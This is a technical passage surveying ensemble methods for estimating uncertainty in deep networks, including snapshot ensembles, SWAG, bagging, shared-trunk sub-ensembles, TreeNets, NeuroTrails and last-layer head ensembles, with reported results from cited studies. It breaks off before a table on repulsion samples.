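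Another test looks for high ground between two networks. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are their weights and $\ell$ is the training loss, the barrier between them is

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a blend of the two networks' weights. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 but the halfway blend has a loss of 2.0, the barrier is at least 1.9, and the two networks lie in separate low-loss regions, or basins.

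In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used barriers to find out when in training the paths separate. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both with identical data order, augmentation and rounding. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copy to a different basin. This effect faded quickly, and later in training only larger changes could separate the two networks.

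Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then introduced randomness, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the randomness was there from the start. This seems to contradict what Kwok and colleagues found, but Kwok and colleagues made one small change, whereas Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued until the end of training. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread of accuracy, which can be large even among networks in the same basin.

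In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, networks that started from pretrained weights were orders of magnitude more stable. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may therefore stay in a single basin, where the landscape account predicts less diversity. The gain in stability varied between tasks, however, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

### Several members from one training run

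A snapshot ensemble gets its members from a single training run by cycling the learning rate. In each cycle, the learning rate falls to zero, which lets the network settle, and the program saves a copy. It then raises the learning rate again to push the weights away from that solution. Summers and Dinneen used five cycles of 100 epochs, so five members took 500 epochs instead of the 2,500 that separate runs would need. Each prediction still requires five forward passes, one per member.

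Two separately built five-snapshot ensembles disagreed with each other on 6.1% of images. For ordinary ensembles, the figure was 6.9% with two separately trained members, 5.5% with three and 4.1% with five. By this measure, five snapshots are about as stable as two to three separate networks, which is a good result for one training run. The comparison measures the stability of the averaged prediction and does not directly test the uncertainty estimates.

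SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, creates ensemble members without learning-rate cycles. Late in a run, the program keeps the learning rate high enough for the weights to keep moving and records them at intervals. It calculates their mean and how they vary around it, fits a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and draws new sets of weights from that distribution, each of which is a member. Training takes little more computation than a single run, and the program can draw any number of members, but they all surround one solution. They can therefore show how uncertain the weights are within a region but miss any disagreement between regions.

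MultiSWAG fits a separate Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks, which restores the differences between regions and adds variation within them. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods covering several regions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. However, five Gaussians require five training runs, so MultiSWAG no longer saves training compute. Prediction also takes more compute than in a deep ensemble, since 20 draws from each of the five Gaussians would take 100 forward passes.

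### Why resampling the data tends to hurt

The resamples used in bagging, called bootstrap samples, come from drawing $n$ examples at random from the $n$ available and putting each one back before the next draw. The chance that a particular example appears at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n}\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.63$$

so each member never sees about 37% of the data.

Resampling the training data often helps ensembles of decision trees. A standard tree-growing algorithm returns the same tree whenever it gets the same data, so the trees need some source of variation, and the added diversity more than makes up for each tree being weaker. Deep networks differ even when trained on the same data, so resampling deprives each network of data to create diversity that was available without it.

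In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) compared random starting weights with bagging. On CIFAR-10, a single network was 77.1% accurate. Averaging four networks with different random starts raised accuracy to 80.7%, bagging four networks that shared their initial weights raised it to 78.4%, and using both methods raised it to 79.0%. In one ImageNet test, a single network trained on all the data reached 58.9%, five bagged networks reached 55.0%, and five networks with different random starts reached 64.1%.

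Lee and colleagues also found that at least one of the four CIFAR-10 members was right 89.9% of the time with both random starts and bagging, so when one bagged member was wrong, another was often still right. The bagged members' averaged predictions were worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to members that were confidently wrong. To separate the effect of missing examples from that of duplicates, they trained networks on 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell about as much as with bagging, so the missing examples caused most of the drop.

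Bagging leaves each network with fewer distinct training examples, which can explain why it hurts deep ensembles. However, *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler baselines.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that this test covered only small ensembles, tasks with little noise, and predictions for one input at a time. They argue that a good estimate should also predict several labels jointly. Suppose a coin always lands on the same side, and half of an ensemble's members predict heads every time while the other half predict tails. The members' average probability of heads on one toss is 50%, as for a fair coin, so scoring single tosses would miss that the ensemble correctly implies two tosses will match.

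Dwaracherla and colleagues bootstrap linear regression by keeping every example and adding random noise to each member's targets. The added noise is larger where the real data are noisier, so members differ more about the relationships that the data determine least. With the right settings and enough members, the ensemble matches the exact Bayesian answer. Random starts alone produce no diversity in this problem because every member reaches the same solution. The researchers conclude that bootstrapping helps when the ratio of signal to noise varies substantially between inputs and adds little when it is uniform. This is consistent with the results on standard image benchmarks, where labels are mostly clean.

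### How much of the uncertainty seeds capture

Networks trained on a different sample from the same source would have learned something slightly different. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out that a deep ensemble cannot measure this variation, because all its members are trained on the same data, and argue that a calibrated uncertainty estimate needs to include it.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures how much uncertainty due to the training data is missing when an ensemble's networks differ only in their random seeds. For CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates made 25 versions of the training set, keeping every example but weighting it randomly, and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each version. They split the mutual information of all 625 networks into disagreement between datasets and disagreement between seeds within a dataset. The part due to the data was, on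 average, 11% as large as the part due to seeds. It was 30% as large on ImageNet (with ten versions and ten seeds), 37% on news articles with a pretrained language model, and 66% on a set of only 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble closely reproduced the part due to seeds, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

Varying the seed therefore captures most of the variation in these four tasks, but misses a substantial part when data are scarce. Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. That does not follow from the split alone, because more data can also reduce the disagreement between seeds. If two networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong, anything that lowers the error rate should also lower their disagreement.

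### Errors that every run shares

Variation between runs, whether from seeds or data, is only part of epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) focuses on bias, which all members of an ensemble share. This bias can come from the choice of architecture or from regularisation, the constraints that stop a network from fitting noise.

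Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they are noisy. A regularised deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations. Its members made similar errors there, so they disagreed little. They also overestimated the noise, because a network trained to predict its own variance treats all its error as noise, including error that a better model would remove. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member's mean is off by the same 0.5, each member learns a variance of about 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, while the variance between members is zero.

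Flaws in the training data can have the same effect. If annotators consistently label one kind of truck as a car, every run learns the mistake, and bootstrap resampling doesn't correct the labels. Larger networks may make such errors harder to notice, since Kirsch found that disagreement tends to collapse as models grow.

In Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet experiments, networks misclassified 28.1% of images on average, but a typical pair disagreed on only 20.7%. When one network is wrong and the other agrees with it, both give the same wrong label, so a typical pair must share a wrong label on at least 7.4% of all images.

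## Sharing the early layers and repeating the later ones

A deep ensemble trains every layer of every member from scratch, and some of that work may be redundant. Lee and colleagues point out that the early layers of image networks tend to learn simple, generic features that vary little between networks, while later layers learn features specific to the task. A sub-ensemble computes the early features once, in a shared trunk, and passes them to several separate heads. This saves more computation when the trunk accounts for a larger share of the total, but it harms the uncertainty estimate more if the members would have disagreed more with separate trunks.

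### Training heads on a frozen trunk

*Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) divides a network into a trunk $t$ and a head $h$, so that its output for an input $x$ is $h(t(x))$.

1. Train one complete network in the usual way.
2. Freeze the trunk, so that its weights no longer change, and keep the trained head as the first member.
3. Attach a new head with random starting weights to the frozen trunk, and train only that head on the same training set. Repeat until there are $M$ heads.
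4. For a new input, run the trunk once, run every head on the trunk's output, and average the probabilities as in a deep ensemble.

Every head trains on the full dataset, without bootstrap resampling, so the heads differ only because of randomness in their own training. The extended version, *Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2023), argues, as Lee and colleagues do, that convolutional networks build up features in a hierarchy, so several members should be able to reuse the lower levels.

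### How much computation sharing saves

Let $T$ be the cost of running the trunk once and $K$ the cost of running one head. A deep ensemble runs $M$ trunks and $M$ heads, while a sub-ensemble runs one trunk and $M$ heads, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{M(T+K)}{T+MK}$$

With ten members, the speed-up is 5.3 if the trunk takes 90% of a network's computation, but only 1.8 if it takes half. Adding heads raises the speed-up towards a limit of $(T+K)/K$, which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

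Valdenegro-Toro counted the arithmetic operations in two networks with up to 15 members. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the speed-up was between about 1.5 and 2.5. ResNet-20 has three stacks of layers that need roughly equal amounts of computation, so for 15 members the formula gives a similar range, from 1.5 when two stacks are repeated to 2.6 when only one is. For a second network, similar to the older VGG design, the speed-up reached 15, the maximum for 15 members, which is possible only when the heads need almost no computation.

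Sharing the trunk also reduces the computation needed for training, but by less. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training a complete network takes about $3(T+K)$ per example. Training a new head takes about $T+3K$, because each example still has to pass forward through the frozen trunk. If the trunk takes 90% of the computation, ten members need a little under half the training computation of a deep ensemble. Storing the trunk's outputs and reusing them for every head would save more, but this doesn't work with random augmentation, which changes the images each time.

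The formula also works for much larger networks. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) attached ten heads to DepthAnythingV2, a pretrained network that estimates how far away each pixel of a photograph is. In the smallest version, one network needs 67 billion operations per image, the sub-ensemble needs 177 billion, and ten complete networks would need 668 billion, so the speed-up is 3.8. The measured times agree fairly well. The sub-ensemble took 36.5 milliseconds per image and a single network took 12.9, so ten runs of the single network would take 3.5 times as long as the sub-ensemble.

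A head with few parameters can still require a lot of computation. In *Efficient Multi-task Uncertainties for Joint Semantic Segmentation and Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues built sub-ensembles from SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Their operation and parameter counts imply that SegFormer's head has about 12% of the parameters but performs about two thirds of the computation. By the formula, ten heads on one trunk would be only 1.4 times as fast as ten complete networks.

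The paper reports a much larger speed advantage on street scenes, where the sub-ensemble took 132 milliseconds and the deep ensemble 668. But a single network took 17.9 milliseconds, so ten runs should take about 179. Most of the fivefold difference seems to come from overhead in running the separate networks, which better software might remove. On a second dataset, the paper gives two speeds for the same deep ensemble, 716 milliseconds per image in one place and 5.6 images per second (179 milliseconds each) in another. The sub-ensemble took 180 milliseconds, so it was faster only if the first figure is right.

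### What one trunk leaves out

Suppose we could train many trunks and many heads on each. Let $f$ be the probability that a randomly chosen member gives to some class. The law of total variance splits the disagreement among all the members into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid t]\big)$$

The first part is the disagreement between heads on the same trunk, averaged over trunks. The second is the disagreement between trunks after averaging over each trunk's heads. A sub-ensemble has only one trunk, so it can estimate only the first part.

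For example, suppose that half of all trunks lead to heads that give a class a probability of 0.7 or 0.9, and the other half lead to heads that give it 0.1 or 0.3. The variance is 0.01 within each trunk and 0.09 between trunks, for a total of 0.10. A sub-ensemble built on one trunk would have a variance of about 0.01, and its average prediction would be close to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the trunk. Adding heads would only make the estimate of 0.01 more precise.

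The average prediction has the same problem. If the heads are independent given the trunk, then across repeated training the sub-ensemble's average has a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid t]\big) + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid t)\big]$$

With ten heads in the example, this is 0.091, compared with 0.010 for ten complete networks. Averaging reduces the random variation from individual heads but not from the trunk they share. This is consistent with an experiment in which Valdenegro-Toro trained ten sub-ensembles, each on its own trunk. Each sub-ensemble's error and NLL correlated strongly with those of the network that had supplied its trunk.

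The law does not determine how large the missing part is. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured its effect in a model that predicts a robot's movements step by step. The study compared independent networks to shared-trunk ensembles of five heads, and measured overconfidence as the ratio of the actual error to the predicted spread. At 100 steps ahead, the ratio for the independent networks was about half as large, and the true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction about 7 percentage points more often. Most of the improvement at that range came from a wider spread, as expected from the variance argument. At 368 steps, 57% of the improvement came from the independent networks' more accurate predictions.

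Multiplying the spread of the heads' predictions by a constant can correct for a shared trunk only if sharing shrinks the spread by the same factor on every input. This is least likely to hold for unfamiliar inputs, because the trunk can map them to features similar to those of familiar inputs, and every head receives the same features.

Valdenegro-Toro trained the VGG-like network to classify SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and then tested it on unfamiliar images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. The OOD score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which cannot exceed 2.30 with ten classes.

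| Members | AUROC, sub-ensemble | AUROC, deep ensemble | Mean entropy on CIFAR-10, sub-ensemble | Mean entropy on CIFAR-10, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 | 0.195 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 | 0.867 | 1.325 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 1.589 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 1.009 | 1.665 |

Adding four heads raised the AUROC by 0.302, so heads that share a trunk can disagree about unfamiliar images. However, 15 heads still performed worse than five complete networks. When both had 15 members, the sub-ensemble ranked 2.7% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.4% for the deep ensemble.

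It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from sharing. A sub-ensemble with one head is an ordinary network, so the scores in the first row should be nearly equal, but they differ by 0.132. The sub-ensemble's first network was apparently poor for this purpose, and all the later heads used its trunk. Repeating the comparison with many trunks would separate the effect of a poor trunk from the average effect of sharing.

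On ordinary house-number images, the sub-ensemble's mean entropy fell slightly as heads were added, from 0.051 to 0.040, while the deep ensemble's rose from 0.054 to 0.130 as networks were added.

### Where to branch

The choice of branching point balances saving computation against diversity. Branching earlier gives each member more layers of its own, so the ensemble can measure some of the disagreement between trunks that sharing would hide. If the members share no layers, they form a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles that repeat only the output layer as the other end of this range.

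Valdenegro-Toro compared several branching points on three datasets:

- For handwritten digits, the network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Repeating the fully connected layers gave a higher error than a deep ensemble. Repeating one convolutional layer as well made the errors comparable. NLL was about the same in all three cases.
- For CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 sub-ensembles had an error about 2% higher than the deep ensemble's. NLL was only slightly worse, especially when the heads contained two of the three stacks.
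- For house numbers, error rose steadily as the heads got shorter. The shortest of four head lengths gained almost nothing in NLL from extra members. The second was clearly better, and from the third onwards NLL was very close to that of a deep ensemble.

The 15-fold speed-up came from the shortest heads on house numbers, which barely improved NLL. These heads were fast because they repeated very little of the network, but that also left little in them that could differ. The middle two head lengths were 2 to 5 times faster than a deep ensemble and had only slightly worse NLL, so they are a more useful guide to what the method offers.

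In all these tests, sub-ensembles matched the deep ensemble's NLL more easily than its error rate. An application that needs sensible probabilities may therefore work with more shared layers than one that needs the highest accuracy. The tests used small networks and easy datasets, and Valdenegro-Toro left ImageNet for later work.

### Training the trunk and heads together

The features in a frozen trunk suit the first head, and the later heads have to use them unchanged. The alternative is to train everything at once, as Lee and colleagues did with TreeNets. The early layers of a TreeNet form a trunk that splits into branches, each with its own loss. The trunk's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the branches, so its features have to be useful to every branch. After training, each path from the input to an output is a complete classifier.

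"Why M Heads Are Better than One" compares TreeNets trained on ImageNet with different numbers of shared layers. The table gives the accuracy from averaging the predictions of five members, built from a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers.

| Layers that the members share | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (separate networks) | 59.5% |
| First convolutional layer | 59.6% |
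| First two | 59.3% |
| First three | 58.4% |
| First four | 57.7% |
| All five | 55.3% |
| Whole network (a single model) | 56.8% |

Sharing one or two layers had essentially no effect on accuracy, as the differences were smaller than the variation between trials. Sharing each further layer lowered accuracy, and the ensemble that shared all five did worse than a single network.

A second architecture, Network in Network, gave different results. A single network reached 58.9% accuracy and an ordinary ensemble 64.1%, while TreeNets reached between 65.5% and 65.7% at all six branching points. The right amount of sharing therefore depends on the architecture, and designers have to test it. The best TreeNet had only 7% fewer parameters than the full ensemble, so its main advantage was higher accuracy.

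Lee and colleagues suggest that the trunk learned better features because it was trained through several branches at once. Each TreeNet branch was about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a separately trained network. The branches probably gained less from being averaged, since these figures imply a gain of roughly 4 points for the Network in Network branches, compared with 5.2 points for separate networks. Sharing the trunk is good for accuracy but may weaken the uncertainty estimates, and these experiments did not measure NLL, calibration or OOD detection.

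Joint training can also make the heads too similar. *DGRNet* (2026), a method for outlining brain tumours in scans, calls this "view collapse": the heads converge on identical predictions because the gradients they share dominate training. DGRNet gives each head its own learned scaling and shifting of the trunk's features, so that the heads receive different inputs. Heads on a frozen trunk cannot influence each other in this way, although they all use the same features. *Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) describes a hoped-for benefit of joint training, that each head gains from what the others contribute to the shared layers.

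As a compromise, Landgraf and colleagues train the trunk and ten heads in a single run, but each batch updates only one head, and the heads take turns. The trunk learns from every batch, while each head learns from a different tenth of them, which is meant to introduce as much randomness as possible. In the DepthAnythingV2 experiments, this scheme added only about 5–10% to the training time.

The drawback is that each head receives only a tenth of the updates, or 25 epochs' worth in a 250-epoch run. The DepthAnythingV2 runs lasted only 25 epochs, and on a dataset of 795 indoor photographs in batches of 16, each head received about 124 updates. If the program reshuffles the images every epoch, each head never trains on about 7% of them. Some of the disagreement between such heads may come from incomplete training, and it is unclear whether such disagreement is as informative as other disagreement.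 The scheme has nevertheless spread to other pretrained networks. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applies it to several heads on the encoder of SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model.

### Results for segmentation and depth

Landgraf and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of sub-ensembles with deep ensembles in their SegFormer experiments. One of their models both labels each pixel with a class and estimates its depth. They tested it on street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor photographs from NYUv2, with ten heads per task in the sub-ensemble and ten networks in the deep ensemble.

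They measured segmentation accuracy as mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For depth, they used the root mean squared error. They counted a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the average for its image, and recorded the share of wrong pixels this rule flagged.

| Dataset and method | mIoU | ECE | Wrong class labels flagged | Depth error | Wrong depths flagged |
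|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, single network | 0.738 | 0.028 | 59.2% | 7.54 | 47.2% |
| Cityscapes, sub-ensemble | 0.749 | 0.009 | 69.6% | 7.44 | 46.3% |
| Cityscapes, deep ensemble | 0.755 | 0.015 | 60.9% | 7.16 | 49.3% |
| NYUv2, single network | 0.466 | 0.151 | 65.9% | 0.558 | 44.6% |
| NYUv2, sub-ensemble | 0.461 | 0.077 | 69.2% | 0.584 | 40.3% |
| NYUv2, deep ensemble | 0.481 | 0.122 | 68.2% | 0.552 | 45.3% |

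The deep ensemble made the most accurate predictions in both tasks. For segmentation, however, the sub-ensemble was better calibrated on both datasets and flagged more of the wrong labels, which is surprising because it was designed to approximate the deep ensemble with less computation.

Two other results suggest the advantage is less general. Because a method can flag more errors by flagging more pixels, Landgraf and colleagues also report the share of pixels that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The sub-ensemble led on this measure on Cityscapes (0.844 against 0.828) but trailed on NYUv2 (0.723 against 0.733). When the network performed only segmentation on Cityscapes, the sub-ensemble's ECE was 0.037, slightly worse than the 0.033 of both the single network and the deep ensemble.

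For depth, the sub-ensemble flagged fewer of the wrong pixels than a single network did, and the same happened on both datasets when the network estimated depth alone. The single network is a strong baseline because it already estimates the noise by predicting a variance for each pixel. Adding disagreement between heads on one trunk to that estimate did not help, but the deep ensemble, which added disagreement between complete networks, flagged more errors in all four comparisons.

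Unfamiliar conditions would test the shared trunk more severely. *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to simulated fog and rain, but tested only the single network and the deep ensemble. In the thickest fog, the deep ensemble flagged 64.4% of wrong class labels and the single network 59.3%. The sub-ensemble's good calibration on ordinary street scenes is weak evidence of how it would behave in fog.

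The DepthAnythingV2 study compared the sub-ensemble with other inexpensive methods but not with a deep ensemble. It set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so a random score would flag about half of the errors. With the largest version on NYUv2, the sub-ensemble flagged 73.4% of the errors, while a single network that predicted its own variance flagged 91.2% in less than half the time. The single network also did better on Cityscapes and on photographs of household objects.

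On aerial photographs the order reversed, at least for the smallest version. The sub-ensemble flagged 46.7% of the errors and the variance-predicting network only 23.7%, so both did worse than chance. Landgraf and colleagues think the large distances in these images disrupted the training of the variance.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a trunk. The sub-ensemble's heads predicted depth but not variance, so its score measured only their disagreement, while the rival's score estimated noise. Heads that also predicted variance, as in the SegFormer experiments, would combine the two. Much of the error in data like these seems to occur at recognisably difficult places, such as the edges of objects, so omitting the noise estimate puts the sub-ensemble at a disadvantage.

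### Sparse heads

*NeuroTrails* (2025) observes that TreeNet heads often remain too similar. It keeps the shared trunk but makes the whole network sparse, leaving out most of the possible connections between units. Each head begins with its own random weights and connections. The trunk and heads then train together on the average of the heads' losses.

During training, the method also removes the weakest connections in each part of the network at regular intervals and adds the same number elsewhere. In the image experiments, it adds them where the gradient is largest, because a new connection there should reduce the loss fastest. The heads can therefore develop different connections as well as different weights. To make a prediction, the method averages the heads' logits.

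The table compares results on CIFAR-100, using a wide residual network as the base. Computation is measured relative to one ordinary network. The three-head version of NeuroTrails is missing 80% of its connections, and the five-head version is missing 90%.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.086 | 1.00 |
| TreeNet, three heads | 83.2% | 0.673 | 0.052 | 2.91 |
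| Full ensemble, three networks | 83.3% | 0.663 | 0.042 | 3.00 |
| NeuroTrails, three heads | 83.8% | 0.681 | 0.044 | 0.47 |
| NeuroTrails, five heads | 83.9% | 0.675 | 0.041 | 0.37 |

NeuroTrails was more accurate than the full ensemble and about as well calibrated, but its NLL was worse. An ensemble of sparse networks with no shared trunk had the best NLL in the study, 0.623. The ordinary TreeNet saved only 3% of the operations here, although its members shared a third of the network's blocks.

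On ImageNet, NeuroTrails beat the full ensemble on NLL (0.861 against 0.877) and accuracy (78.1% against 77.5%), but its ECE was worse (0.038 against 0.031). The full ensemble's figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The ordinary TreeNet was also more accurate than the full ensemble, at 78.1%.

NeuroTrails did best on text. The researchers trained language models with 350 million parameters from scratch and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A single model scored 22.80, three separate models 21.25, a TreeNet 21.06 and NeuroTrails 20.70. NeuroTrails' NLL was about 0.026 lower than that of the separate models. Only 10% of its connections were missing, and a prediction took about twice the computation of a single model, compared with three times for the separate models.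 The researchers measured the quality of the averaged predictions on ordinary web text, but not whether the heads disagreed more on unfamiliar text.

NeuroTrails also directly measures how the branching point affects diversity. It varies how many of the base network's 12 blocks of layers belong to the three heads.

| Blocks in each head | Images on which members disagree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
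| 2 | 2.9% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 11.2% | 82.9% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| 8 | 14.6% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| 12 (no shared trunk) | 16.0% | 83.6% |
| Full ensemble of ordinary networks | 15.4% | 83.6% |

Disagreement rose with every block added to the heads, as the variance argument predicts, and most of the increase came by the fourth block. Heads with two blocks disagreed on less than a fifth as many images as members with no shared trunk, and heads with four blocks disagreed on about 70% as many.

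The researchers conclude that disagreement has an ideal range because accuracy peaked at eight blocks. The evidence for the lower limit is strong, since short heads were clearly worse. The upper limit is less certain because accuracy with 8, 10 and 12 blocks differed by at most 0.34 points, and the paper's own figures for the full ensemble vary by about as much, from 83.3% to 83.6%. Even if accuracy does peak at eight blocks, a different branching point may give the best uncertainty estimates.

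NeuroTrails also saves less time on real hardware than its operation count implies. The three-headed version needs about a sixth as many operations as the full ensemble and half as many as a single network. On an ordinary processor, with software designed for sparse networks, it handled 26.5 images per second, compared with 18.7 for the full ensemble and 55.8 for the single network. Removing 95% of the connections raised its speed to 52.1 images per second, with an accuracy of 83.1%.

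## Repeating only the output layer

In the kind of sub-ensemble that takes the least compute, each head is only the network's output layer. The trunk turns an input $x$ into $d$ features $\phi(x)$, and head $m$ computes the logits $W_m\phi(x)+b_m$. All heads receive the same features, so they can differ only in $W_m$ and $b_m$. With $K$ classes, a head has $dK+K$ parameters. For a wide residual network with 640 features and 100 classes, ten heads have 641,000 parameters, less than 2% of the network's total, and add almost no prediction time.

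### Inputs with the same features

Suppose each input consists of two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data. The trunk can ignore $x_2$ without raising the training loss, so suppose that $\phi(x)=x_1$. There are two classes, and one head computes the difference between their logits as $\phi(x)$, while the other computes it as $3\phi(x)$.

The inputs (2, 50) and (2, −300) are both unlike the training data, but they have the same feature, 2, as the familiar input (2, 0). The heads therefore assign the leading class probabilities of 0.88 and 0.998 for all three inputs, and the ensemble's uncertainty is identical. Adding more heads or training them differently would not change this. Researchers call this problem feature collapse.

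Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) give a less artificial example in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. A network that only has to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 might rely on whether the image contains a straight line, a feature that would not reveal that a 7 is unfamiliar.

### Why the heads tend to agree

Heads can also agree on inputs with unusual features, because training each head on a frozen trunk means solving the same convex problem. For example, if a head has one weight $w$ and a loss of $(w-2)^2$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 halves the distance to 2 at every step. Two such heads that start at 0 and 5 are about 0.005 apart after ten steps.

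Cross-entropy is also convex in a head's weights when the features are fixed. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes the loss strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. (If two different heads both had the lowest possible loss, a head halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is impossible.) The loss for a head therefore lacks the separate basins that make complete networks differ.

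Without weight decay, some differences from random initialization can remain after training. If a feature is always 0 in training, its weight in each head receives no gradient and keeps its random starting value, so the heads disagree on a new input where that feature is nonzero. Weight decay would shrink those weights towards zero and remove the disagreement.

Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained 32 linear heads on the frozen features of a small image classifier and compared the directions of their weight vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, and it was 0.73 on a stronger network, a ResNet-18. The convex loss explains these results better than the paper's explanation, which is that the heads converge because they share gradients through the trunk, since a frozen trunk receives no gradients.

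Joint training may make the convergence worse. In a test on handwritten digits with two-layer heads, the variance between the heads' predictions was 0.000124 with a frozen trunk and 0.000023 when the trunk and heads trained together. However, the heads' internal activations differed slightly more after joint training (0.024 against 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1). Diversity was very low in both cases on either measure.

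### Different class weights for each head

Galdran, Verjans and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration*, give each head a different loss. They train the trunk and $M$ heads together on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \bar p_y - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\omega^m_y \ln p_{m,y}$$

where $y$ is the true class, $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $\omega^m_y$ is the weight that head $m$ puts on class $y$. Each head has high weights for a random subset of the classes and low weights for the rest. With four classes and two heads, the weights could be (2, ½, 2, ½) and (½, 2, ½, 2). The scheme requires at least as many classes as heads.

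The gradient at head $m$'s logits shows why the weights matter:

$$\left(\omega^m_y + \frac{p_{m,y}}{\sum_i p_{i,y}}\right)(p_m - \mathbf{y})$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere. If two heads make the same prediction and have the same class weights, they receive the same gradient. With weights of 2 and ½, the factor in front is 2.5 for one head and 1 for the other, so their updates differ.

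The weights also distort each head's probabilities. Suppose two classes are equally likely for some input, and each head minimises only its own weighted loss. A head with weights (2, ½) then predicts (0.8, 0.2), and one with weights (½, 2) predicts (0.2, 0.8). Their average is correct, but their mutual information is 0.193 however much data they are trained on. Disagreement between these heads is therefore a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Galdran and colleagues evaluate only the averaged prediction.

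They tested that prediction on two sets of medical images, one of colon tissue and one from endoscopies, with three architectures each. The deep ensemble was more accurate than the four heads in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, but the four heads had a lower ECE in five and a lower NLL in four. On endoscopy images with a ResNet-50, for example, the ECE was 0.063 for one network, 0.038 for the deep ensemble and 0.022 for the four heads.

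However, temperature scaling provides much of this gain without extra heads. It lowered the single network's NLL on those endoscopy images from 0.419 to 0.320, compared with 0.300 for the four heads. On the colon images with a Swin Transformer, the scaled single network had an NLL of 0.425, better than both the four heads (0.467) and the deep ensemble (0.448). Galdran and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the deep ensemble, so its worse calibration might also be easy to fix.

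### Repulsion between heads

Steger and colleagues keep the trunk frozen and push the heads' predictions apart on chosen inputs, called repulsion samples. (Earlier work used the same kind of repulsion between complete networks.) Let $f_i$ be head $i$'s predictions on a batch of these samples. Each step changes the head's weights $\theta_i$ in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ln p(\theta_i \mid \text{data}) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i}k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)}, \qquad k(f_i,f_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert}{\nu}\right)$$

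The first term fits the training data, as in ordinary training. The second lowers $k$, the similarity between heads. With two heads, it pushes their predictions apart with a strength of about $0.5/\nu$ when they nearly coincide and $0.05/\nu$ when they are $3\nu$ apart, so the push weakens as the predictions separate. Each training step needs an extra batch of inputs, but only the small heads need training.

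Whether this works depends largely on the choice of repulsion samples. The table shows AUROC on three kinds of unfamiliar image for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100.

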